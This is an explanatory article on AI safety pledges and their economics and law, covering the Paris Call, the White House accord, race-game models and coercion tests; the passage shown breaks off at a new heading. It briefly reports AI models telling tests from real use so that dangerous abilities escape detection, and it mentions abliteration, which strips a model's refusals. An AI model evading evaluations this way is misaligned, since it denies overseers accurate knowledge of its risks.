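# Voluntary commitments in technology governance: when they improve integrity and when they turn coercive or performative

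## What a voluntary commitment is and how it can succeed or fail

On 9 November 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several smaller AI companies signed a declaration in Paris alongside a group of national leaders. Among other things, developers of the most advanced AI models promised to build "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control" that also cover training and internal use. The Dutch foreign ministry files the text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as a diplomatic statement. It includes no penalty for a company that never builds the mechanisms, and nobody has the job of checking whether companies do.

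A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise by a firm or person to act in a way that no law requires when the promise is made. Firms made such promises about chemicals, greenhouse gases and online content long before they made them about AI. A pledge can be ready in weeks, while a statute takes years, and it can cover companies in several countries at once. The obvious worry is that a promise is easy to make when nobody enforces it.

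The value of a pledge depends partly on its integrity, meaning that the signer keeps doing what it promised and others can check that it does. A developer shows integrity if it promises a shutdown mechanism, builds one into every model it trains over the following years, and lets outside engineers test it. A pledge is performative when it earns the signer credit without changing what the signer does, as when a developer attends the signing ceremony, gets favourable press and carries on as before. A pledge is coercive when a firm signs because refusing would bring a penalty it should not have to face. For example, an official might hint that a company that doesn't sign will lose an unrelated public contract.

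More than one of these words can apply to the same pledge. A developer that already had a working off switch fully keeps its Paris promise, but signing changed nothing, so the pledge is both honest and performative. A firm that signed under an improper threat may still keep its word scrupulously.

### Five forms of pledge

The simplest voluntary commitment is a firm's own policy. In AI, this is usually a published safety framework, which describes how a developer tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most frameworks follow an if-then pattern. The company names a worrying ability, tests each new model for it, and decides in advance which protections to add if a model has it. Something close to this happened in 2025, when several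 companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. A company can adopt such a policy without the agreement of other firms, and can change it later on its own.

In a joint industry pledge, competitors adopt a common text, often through their trade association. Chemical producers did this in the 1980s with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental promises that their national associations ran.

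In a government-brokered pledge, officials invite the firms, host the signing and sometimes sign as well. Most of the well-known AI pledges are of this type. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that President Trump signed one with leading technology executives at the White House on 29 September 2026 and called it "morally binding".

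A code attached to a law is voluntary in a narrower sense. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide variety of tasks. Independent experts then drafted a code of practice that describes one way to meet those duties. A company that declines the code must still meet the duties, so it is mostly choosing how to comply.

Finally, individuals such as researchers can make pledges. In 2018, thousands of people signed a pledge never to work on autonomous weapons, organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit.

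In practice the forms overlap. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments brokered a joint text under which each signing company had to publish its own safety framework. Pledges can also become law. The White House accord includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", and Bengio and colleagues found that a few jurisdictions had begun to make some risk management practices compulsory, though most remained voluntary. Because a pledge can later become law, its definition has to include the words "when the promise is made".

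### From joining to revision

Every pledge passes through six steps, and it can fail at any of them.

1. Joining: a firm decides whether to sign, and the firms whose conduct matters most may stay away.
2. Wording: the parties settle what a signer must do, and they may choose phrases so loose that no conduct could break them.
3. Carrying out: the signer's staff turn the sentence into budgets, tests and rules, or the sentence never reaches the people who build the product.
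4. Review: someone checks whether the signer has kept the promise, but the checker may depend on the signer for money or access, or there may be no checker at all.
5. Consequence: a breach should cost the signer something, and often it costs nothing because nobody with power over the firm reacts.
6. Revision: the signer or the group updates the text as the technology changes, and may use the occasion to drop whatever has begun to hurt.

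The first two steps can come in either order. A company that joins the Paris declaration late accepts the existing wording, while a founding signer may have helped negotiate it.

Failures early in the sequence tend to cause failures later. If a pledge has no definite meaning, a reviewer can't tell whether it was kept, and without a review, nobody finds a breach to punish. A pledge's review mechanism is the arrangement for checking it, whoever does the checking.

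A voluntary commitment can fail even when it is made in good faith. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more commonly distinguish between a test and real use, and that a dangerous ability could therefore go undetected before release. A developer that promised to test for such an ability might run every test it described and still miss it.

### Who joins, and what signing adds

Two of these failures, adverse selection and shirking, are easy to confuse because both leave a pledge with badly behaved members. In adverse selection, a pledge tends to attract firms that want its credit because their conduct is poor. The term comes from insurance, where the people most eager to buy a policy are often those who expect to claim on it. Similarly, a chemical company with several recent spills has more to gain from joining an industry pledge than a company that nobody complains about. Shirking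 happens after joining, when a firm takes the benefits of the pledge but does not carry it out.

An entry test can keep out firms with bad records, but only inspection can catch a respectable firm that signs and then loses interest. Adverse selection isn't always harmful, however. A company with a history of spills has the most room to improve, and if it joins for the badge and then fixes its valves, the pledge has achieved more than it could have with a clean firm.

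How much a pledge has achieved is the question of additionality, the part of a signer's conduct that would not have happened without the pledge. As a sum it looks trivial:

additionality = what the firm does after signing − what the same firm would have done without signing

Nobody can observe what a developer would have done without its pledge. Suppose a developer gives outside testers two weeks with each new model before it signs, and four weeks afterwards. The pledge seems to have added two weeks, but it added nothing if customers were about to insist on four weeks anyway, and three weeks if competition was about to push the developer down to one. A pledge can also have an effect while visible conduct stays the same, by preventing a decline. A before-and-after comparison, which companies usually offer as proof, therefore shows very little by itself.

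### The main AI pledges, 2023 to 2026

The table lists six pledges that AI developers have joined or helped to write. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined the Seoul pledge after its launch. The row for the White House accord lists the six companies that Duball names in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

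| Pledge and date | Who signed | What they promised | Any review |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies at first, among them Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI; others later | To test models before release, guard them against theft, and develop ways of marking AI-made content | None of the pledge itself; outside experts would take part in testing models |
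| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Sixteen companies at first, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Samsung and Zhipu AI; more by February 2025 | To publish a safety framework, and to hold back a model whose severe risks they cannot keep within set limits | No common reviewer; each company explains what part outsiders play, if any |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | More than twenty companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI; xAI signed the safety chapter only | To document models and respect copyright; makers of the most capable models also promise to assess and limit severe risks | Yes: the European Commission's AI Office |
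| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, White House, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, with President Trump | To set up internal controls, a safety team, outside audits and a board committee | Yes: an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | Nine or ten companies and six to nine countries, depending on the list | To disclose known risks, build shutdown mechanisms and share warnings of serious incidents | No body to check the pledge; developers support independent tests of models "where appropriate" |
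| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | No list of signers; staff of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and others took part | Ten general principles, among them human accountability and safety by design | None |

The White House accord is still being developed. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the government's AI task force has given the companies until 31 December 2026 for two of the four steps and until 31 January 2027 for the other two.

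The declaration, which its French hosts named the Paris Call, has three parts. In the first, governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, and agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. The second covers responsibility and includes the promises about disclosure and shutdown. In it, developers also "acknowledge" the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, including by abliteration, which alters the model's internals so that it stops refusing requests. The third covers warnings. The signers recognise the value of sharing timely information on serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and governments commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that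 the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth.

It is hard to say who signed the declaration because two government lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine countries, but has only nine companies and no civil society groups. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, is only on the Canadian list. The Canadian page describes the declaration as open to new endorsements, which explains the extra countries but not the missing company. Google, Meta, the United States and China are on neither list.

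The wording also differs. In the Dutch version and the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signers stress the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version omits "verification". It may just be an earlier draft that nobody replaced, but anyone who later wants to hold a signer to the text will first have to decide which version applies.

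The Dumfries House Principles began in September 2026, when King Charles III invited AI leaders, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions of international affairs, then developed the wording with the participants in confidential talks. It published the principles on 4 December, and the King gave a reception at Buckingham Palace for those who had contributed.

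The ten principles paraphrased in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) are broad. According to the principles, AI is an essential engine of human progress, and caution with the most advanced systems is common sense. AI must serve people and the environment. Power over it should not go unaccountable, and humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest. The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital one. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly. The last two are that AI can and should create more fulfilling work and widen access to education.

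Each principle comes with more definite "practical implications". According to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), one is that people should have a human to appeal to when AI plays a part in a decision that seriously affects their lives, for instance in a hospital, a court or a school. Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) adds that decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or freedom must stay with a human.

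It is less clear than the headlines suggest whether any company has promised to follow all of the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, but Faisal reports that the document has no list of signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers to "participants" who contributed to the principles, and says the aim is to frame values and limits for judging choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system. The foundation ran the process, so its account probably deserves the most weight. In the same announcement, George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with national governments, writes that "we welcome" the principles, which falls short of promising to follow them. On the strict definition, the principles become a pledge only for a company that publicly commits to keeping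 them.

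## Why firms sign: avoiding regulation, gaining reputation and restraining rivals

Keeping a pledge usually costs money. A developer that promises outside audits has to pay the auditors, give them access to its models and perhaps hold back a release while they work. Much of the theory about why firms accept these costs comes from environmental economics. A firm may sign to avoid a law, to improve its reputation or to escape a race with its competitors. The motive matters for integrity because a firm that signed only to avoid a law, for instance, has little reason to keep its word once the law is no longer coming.

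### The threat of a law

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled talks between a regulator and a polluting firm. A journal version followed in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). If the talks fail, the legislature may impose a mandate. This possibility is the background threat, and it gives the firm a simple rule:

accept the voluntary measure if its cost ≤ probability of a mandate × cost of the mandate

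If a mandate would cost a firm 100 and has a 30% chance of passing, the firm's expected cost is 30. It will therefore accept a voluntary measure that would prevent the mandate and costs up to 30. If the chance of passing rises to 60%, it will accept a measure that costs up to 60. This calculation doesn't depend on the firm's values, and the size of the harm matters only if it makes legislators more likely to act.

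The regulator has to gain too. Segerson and Miceli showed that, with a single firm, a deal that benefits both sides always exists. Suppose a mandate would force the firm to cut 100 tonnes of pollution, and the cost of a cut is the number of tonnes squared, divided by 100. Each tonne is then harder to cut than the one before, so 100 tonnes cost 100 but the first 30 cost only 9. If the legislature has a 30% chance of imposing the mandate, waiting leads to an average cut of 30 tonnes and an average cost to the firm of 30. A regulator who cares only about tonnes would prefer any deal above 30 tonnes to waiting, and the firm would agree to almost 55, which cost it 30. Any deal between those two figures therefore benefits both. With a 60% chance, the range moves up to between 60 and 77 tonnes. Segerson and Miceli likewise found that a bigger threat generally produces a bigger cut. A large enough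 threat can even produce the level that is best for society, though nothing guarantees it.

A deal is harder to reach with several firms, because a firm that stays out still benefits if the others do enough to satisfy the legislature. This free-riding doesn't always prevent an agreement. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that will face an emissions tax unless it meets a joint target, and found that some firms still have reason to take part. For example, if the tax would cost each of ten firms 10 and meeting the target costs 36 in total, four firms could meet it at a cost of 9 each. If one of them left, the other three would have to pay 12 each and would prefer the tax, so the firm that left would pay 10 instead of 9. The four therefore stay, and the other six pay nothing.

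The AI pledges fit the basic model fairly well. In the European Union the mandate already exists, so its probability is effectively 100%, and a company loses nothing by signing the code of practice if doing so costs no more than proving compliance another way. That helps explain why so many companies accepted official review. In the United States the threat was weaker. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) recounts that an executive order of January 2025 revoked the previous administration's federal AI safety requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the White House accord of September 2026 as a deliberately light-touch single page. Two cases can't establish much, however, and the American threat was not zero, since the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's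 *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

If a firm signed because of the threat of a mandate, its good conduct should last about as long as the threat does. A firm that accepted a measure costing 25 when the chance of a mandate was 30% would want to drop it if the chance fell to 10%, since it would then be paying 25 to avoid an expected cost of 10.

### Making the law less likely

So far the firm has taken the chance of a mandate as given. In pre-emption by pledge, it signs to reduce that chance. Suppose a pledge costs 5 and lowers the probability of the same mandate from 30% to 10%. The expected cost of the mandate falls from 30 to 10, so the firm saves 15 after paying for the pledge. It saves this even if the pledge does almost nothing about the harm that worried people.

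A pledge that benefits the firm can still leave society worse off. Suppose the mandate would prevent harm worth 200 at its cost of 100, for a net benefit of 100. If the pledge makes the mandate 20 percentage points less likely, society loses 20 on average. The pledge itself costs another 5, so it has to prevent harm worth at least 25 for society to break even. If it prevents harm worth only 5, society is 20 worse off while the firm is 15 better off. But if the mandate would prevent harm worth only 80, less than its cost, society would gain 4 on average from making it less likely, and the pledge would need to prevent harm worth only 1 to break even.

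*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) makes a more optimistic argument for pre-emption. In its model, consumers who want a law have to spend resources on a political fight, and a firm can deter them by cleaning up enough that the fight is no longer worth it. The consumers could still have fought and chose not to, so presumably they are no worse off than if they had. This reasoning fails if voters or legislators mistake an empty promise for a real one, because they then give up the law and get nothing in return.

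Maxwell and colleagues also tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation, and found that firms reduced their releases when membership grew. This is decent evidence that political pressure changes conduct. It is less clear that firms were responding to the threat of regulation, because a region with many conservationists probably also has more customers, neighbours and employees who dislike pollution.

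Sometimes firms have no serious law to pre-empt. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considered programmes in which a government offers firms modest technical help and good publicity for reaching environmental goals. In Lyon's model, these programmes may be weak tools that officials use when political opposition has made an environmental tax impossible, rather than the cheap substitute for clumsy regulation that earlier models described. Such a programme could still do some good, but it could also make the problem look solved and so take pressure off the tax's opponents.

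Public statements about the White House accord don't settle whether the companies wanted to pre-empt a law. Basu reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", which would be odd if the aim were to convince people that no law was needed. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu read as declaring the mission accomplished. A pledge might therefore pre-empt a law that some signers would welcome, because officials who don't want to legislate can point to the pledge.

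Firms can also use a pledge to shape the law. If a company expects a law anyway, it may prefer one modelled on procedures it already has. In the running example, if such a law cost the firm 20 instead of 100, the firm would save 80 whenever a law passed, or 24 on average given a 30% chance of passage.

A firm that signs a pledge to pre-empt a law gets most of the benefit on the day it signs. It will therefore probably keep the parts of the pledge that legislators are likely to look at, and lose interest if the bill fails. A firm that wants to shape the law has more reason to carry out the pledge, because it needs to show that its model works.

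### The pledge as a club

Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, accept that pre-emption explains some programmes, but note that it can't explain why campaign groups often critical of business have set up their own in forestry and fishing. Their own explanation is that some customers, investors and regulators would reward a careful firm, but they can't see how it operates and have little reason to trust what it says about itself. A voluntary programme gives its members a shared brand that outsiders can recognise. The programme works like a club because only members can use the brand, and one member's use doesn't leave less of it for the others.

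A firm could behave just as well without joining a voluntary club, but membership adds credibility, partly because a firm can change its own policy more easily than an institution's rules. AI developers' own safety frameworks lack this protection. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that the companies also define the risks and choose the criteria themselves.

A programme's brand has to be worth the cost of membership, which can be substantial. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examines ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Setting up the required system and having an outsider audit it cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility. Certified facilities gained reputation mostly among people who knew the field. A Wisconsin regulator called the standard the "gold standard" among programmes of its kind,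 but only one of the three plant managers interviewed thought certification was a signal to consumers.

Strict rules make the brand more valuable because membership proves more, but they also deter firms from joining. Suppose a lenient standard requires 1 unit of effort from each member and attracts thirty firms, a demanding one requires 10 and attracts five, and a very demanding one requires 20 and attracts one. The total effort is 30, 50 and 20 units, so the demanding standard achieves the most. Real programmes face the same tension. Nash found that the American government programmes with the largest regulatory rewards tend to have the fewest members, and traced this to how the programmes are designed. A programme can avoid this problem by offering several levels, as the LEED certificate for green buildings does with Certified, Silver, Gold and Platinum.

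Having more members also makes a brand better known, and so more useful to each member. But if every firm belongs, people can no longer use membership to tell which firms are careful.

Members may also receive unadvertised favours. In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to join 33/50, a programme for reducing toxic releases. Innes and Sam (2008) report that the agency called participation "enforcement neutral". Yet Potoski and Prakash, citing Innes and Sam's work, report that inspection rates afterwards fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for companies that had stayed out. A company that expects fewer inspections has a reason to join that is unrelated to public opinion.

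Industries sometimes want every firm to join, because an accident at one damages the reputation of them all. Potoski and Prakash observe that large and profitable firms tend to lead such efforts because they have the most to lose. A similar concern probably lay behind the White House accord, which came after what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the accord to a conversation involving Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. At the White House, Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence in the technology, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said, "Safety is how trust is earned." Both statements concern reputation, but executives who mainly wanted to avoid a law would have said much the same in public.

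Because five leading American developers have all signed the accord, customers can't use it to tell them apart. At most it can improve the reputation of the whole group. Each company therefore has an incentive to shirk, since it shares in the improved reputation whether or not it does the work.

Potoski and Prakash list three remedies for shirking: outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. The accord includes outside audits, but Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that it sets no penalties and doesn't require the companies to publish the results. A firm that signs for its reputation can be expected to keep the promises its audience can check, but under this accord the audience can check very little.

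Who runs the club also matters. In an economic model also titled *Green Clubs*, a government that can't control the club's size may prefer to let the industry run it when monitoring is perfect and the public benefits are fairly low. Neither condition holds for AI safety pledges, because tests can miss dangerous abilities and the potential harms are enormous.

### Escaping a race

AI developers have said for years that competition could make them less careful. In its Charter, OpenAI warns that late-stage development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). A company might want to slow down but fear that its rivals won't. A pledge could help by restraining all of them at once.

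In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled this idea as a game. Two developers race to take 100 steps. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, and they share it if they finish together. In each round, a developer plays either safe, which costs 1 and moves it one step, or unsafe, which is free and moves it 1.5 steps. The two also split a benefit of 4 per round in proportion to their speed. A developer that wins by playing unsafe may then suffer a disaster and lose everything.

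With a 60% chance of disaster, these numbers give the following average payoffs per round:

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plays safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer plays unsafe | 61 | 31 |

If two developers both play safe, each earns 51 a round: 50 for half the prize, plus 2 from the shared benefit, minus the safety cost of 1. An unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize in two thirds of the time, which is worth 150 a round. It also gets 2.4 from the shared benefit, but has only a 40% chance of avoiding disaster, so its expected payoff is about 61. Each developer does better by playing unsafe whatever its rival does, even though both would do better if both played safe than if both played unsafe.

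This dilemma exists only when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones. Above it, safe play prevails without intervention. These thresholds are based only on the developers' own payoffs. If a disaster also hurt bystanders, unsafe play would harm society at much lower levels of risk.

Han and colleagues then let the developers make a pledge before the race. It takes effect only if both agree, and making it has a small cost. They compared five strategies:

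- Pledge, play safe if the rival also pledged, and punish a rival that breaks its word.
- Pledge and play safe on the same terms, but leave the punishing to others.
- Pledge and cheat by playing unsafe anyway.
- Decline to pledge and openly play unsafe.
- Decline to pledge but play safe regardless.

Developers of the first two types play unsafe if the rival refuses to pledge. Punishment slows the cheat by up to one step per round, and slows the punisher too. The researchers simulated 100 players who tend to copy whichever strategies earn more and occasionally switch at random.

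At low risk, most players ended up openly unsafe, and at high risk most played safe without a pledge. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, players who pledged and punished came to dominate. A rival that refused to pledge couldn't exploit them, because they played unsafe against it, and a rival that pledged and cheated lost the speed that made cheating worthwhile. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survived. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing, although a weaker penalty worked less well in the dilemma zone.

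The word "voluntary" in the paper's title applies only to joining. Once two developers agree, they are bound, and Han and colleagues suggest enforcing the agreement with legal contracts. The main AI pledges lack the features that made safe play spread in the game. A signer of the White House accord doesn't threaten to drop its precautions if a competitor refuses to sign, and nobody slows down a signer that cheats. Without these features, the game gives little reason to expect firms to keep their word, and those that cheat should do well.

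*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a follow-up experiment in which pairs of people played a race with the same payoffs per round but no pledges. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Raising it from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference to how often people played unsafe, and neither did their general taste for risk. The most reliable predictor was the opponent's last move. In the fullest regressions, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply, with the other variables at their baseline. People who had fallen behind also seemed to take more risks, but the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

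The findings about opponents and position come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after their planned hypotheses had failed, and a short game with small stakes is very different from the decisions a company faces. Still, the findings suggest that a pledge might help by letting each developer see that its rivals are being careful. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, which is closer to the real industry.

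### Pledges to slow down

A developer that plays safe in these games is also slower. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI abilities so that safety work can catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention.

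In a model of two competing firms, each can change its speed at any moment, and safety research advances steadily. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing can't last, because each firm would rather hold back to protect its future profits. In between, both racing and holding back are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. A pledge could be most useful in this middle range. It wouldn't need a penalty, since each firm would want to keep its word as long as it believed the other would. Holding back is easier to sustain when safety research advances faster or firms are more patient about profits.

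Gan is much more pessimistic. In Gan's model, three companies go through a "takeoff" from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A company will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the accumulated hazard of catastrophe by enough, and the required reduction is:

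N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning the market, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three companies, r of 0.25%, κ of 0.075 and π of one half, the required reduction is about 8.3% a month. If one rule bound all three companies, none would lose its place in the race by delaying, and each would count the full hazard. The required reduction would then be only 0.25%.

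In the main scenario of Gan's model, racing companies finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. If just one company slows to the pace of the common rule, the others slow from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. One company's slowdown therefore achieves only 27% of the reduction the common rule would. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because every signer would gain by speeding up again. The White House accord contains no promise about speed. Its audits might lead companies to put more effort into safety, but in the model the companies would respond by racing faster, which would undo part of the benefit.

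The percentages come from an illustrative scenario and aren't forecasts. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The more important difference from Fudenberg and Koh is that Gan's companies each pick one level of effort and stick to it, so none can respond to a broken promise by speeding up later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the companies watch each other and react, and the prospect of a renewed race can deter both from breaking their promises.

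Competition may also be less of a race than both models assume. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises work in this field for concentrating on winner-takes-all contests and ignoring the social setting. For example, competitors can share safety benchmarks or test each other's AI models, which gives them reasons to cooperate that a simple race model leaves out.

A large company can also use a pledge to put smaller rivals at a disadvantage. If it already has a safety team and outside auditors, promising to keep them costs it almost nothing, while a smaller competitor that feels obliged to match the promise has to set up both from scratch. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention to slow AI would mainly protect established firms. A company with this motive would probably keep its pledge, but the pledge would add little to what it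 already does.

A company that sincerely wants to escape the race should keep its pledge as long as it can see that its rivals are keeping theirs. This is hard to see in AI, because developers use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh found that such a delay makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before anyone responds.

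## When pressure to join becomes coercion

The background-threat model treats all threatened losses alike. In the model, a firm makes the same calculation whether refusing to join might lead to a costly new law for the whole industry or to an annoyed official cancelling its contract. Most people would say that only the official's threat is coercive. To explain why, they need some idea of what the firm was entitled to before anyone put pressure on it.

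### The baseline test

In a 1969 essay on coercion, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing each proposal with the normal course of events. A threat makes refusing worse than it would normally be, while an offer makes accepting better. If an official promises to lend a firm two engineers for signing a commitment, that is an offer. An official who gets the signature by threatening to cancel the firm's export licence has coerced the firm.

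Deciding what counts as normal is difficult. Nozick imagined an owner who beats a slave every day and then proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does an unpleasant job. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morally ought to happen, because the slave should never be beaten at all. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient would prefer, which makes the owner's proposal a threat.

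In a 1987 book on coercion, Alan Wertheimer relied on the moral baseline and added a second condition. On his account, a proposal is coercive if refusing it would leave someone worse off than they are entitled to be and they have no reasonable alternative to giving in. Suppose a passing boatman will save a drowning swimmer only for $10,000. This proposal is coercive if the boatman has a duty to rescue people, and otherwise it is just a hard bargain.

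The choice of baseline also determines whether pressure to sign a pledge counts as a threat. Suppose a government has let every AI developer use a public supercomputer cheaply, and now announces that only signers of a safety pledge may continue. This is a threat on the usual-course baseline, because a firm that refuses loses access it already had. On the moral baseline, it depends on why the firm had access. If a statute gave every developer a right to use the machine, officials are threatening to take away something the firm is owed. If access was a favour, they have only attached a condition to it.

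One objection is that a moral baseline makes the test circular. People who disagree about what firms are owed will also disagree about what counts as coercion, so calling a pledge coerced won't resolve their dispute. Some philosophers therefore prefer a baseline with no moral content, which lets them establish that coercion occurred before discussing whether it was justified. This has advantages for describing prisons and taxes. It is less useful for pledges, because nearly all pressure makes refusal worse than it was before, so almost every pledge made under pressure would count as coerced. With a moral baseline, people at least argue about the right question, which is whether the firm is entitled to be free of the particular penalty.

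Threatening a general law is different from threatening to punish a firm for refusing to join. No firm is entitled to remain unregulated forever. If officials warn that they will propose compulsory testing unless the industry tests voluntarily, a firm that refuses risks a law that it would have had to obey if the legislature had acted earlier. The law would also bind the firms that signed, and the refuser could lobby against it and challenge it in court. A cancelled licence or a sudden tax inspection would fall on the refuser alone, usually without any of those protections.

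Some pressure is hard to classify as either legitimate or coercive. After the 33/50 programme, for example, inspection rates fell for participants and rose for companies that had stayed out. Companies must accept inspection, but they are entitled to have inspectors choose targets for reasons connected with inspection, such as a record of spills. The extra visits were ordinary regulation if the agency made them because it knew less about non-participants, but a penalty if it made them because those companies had declined to join.

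### How American courts draw the line

American courts have faced the same problem in free speech cases, because officials who can't ban a book may still be able to frighten the people who sell it. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done about the lists, and one distributor stopped selling the listed titles. The state argued that the commission had only given advice, but the Supreme Court looked at how the scheme worked in practice and held that it was unconstitutional censorship.

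The leading modern case is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurers to drop it. According to the complaint, Vullo told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would be less interested in pursuing their breaches of insurance law if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this conduct, if proven, would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

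Lower courts had developed four factors for such cases, and the Supreme Court treated them as useful guides, none of them decisive:

- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient
- whether the recipient perceived a threat
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences

*Vullo* is a difficult case for a simple version of the baseline test because some of the insurance was illegal. The insurers were therefore not entitled to escape a fine, and Vullo was apparently offering them leniency. But a firm is entitled to have a regulator base its decisions about fines on the breach. A regulator who trades those decisions for help against a third party is using public power for a purpose it does not cover, even if every fine would have been lawful on its own.

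A plaintiff who wins on the principle may still not receive damages. When the case went back to the lower courts, a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) limited who may sue over government pressure on platforms. Two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing because they couldn't link particular removals to particular pressure or show that the same harm was likely to recur. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun before much of the pressure. The plaintiffs therefore faced the additionality problem, because they had to show what the platforms would have done without the pressure. A firm that receives a direct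 threat can usually show this more easily than the users or competitors who are harmed when the firm gives in.

These precedents are also narrower than the baseline test because they concern only pressure on speech. A promise to publish risk assessments involves speech fairly directly, but a promise to do more testing may not. If officials bully a company into promising more testing, it might have to rely on procurement law or its right to fair procedure.

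### The European code: pressure with a law behind it

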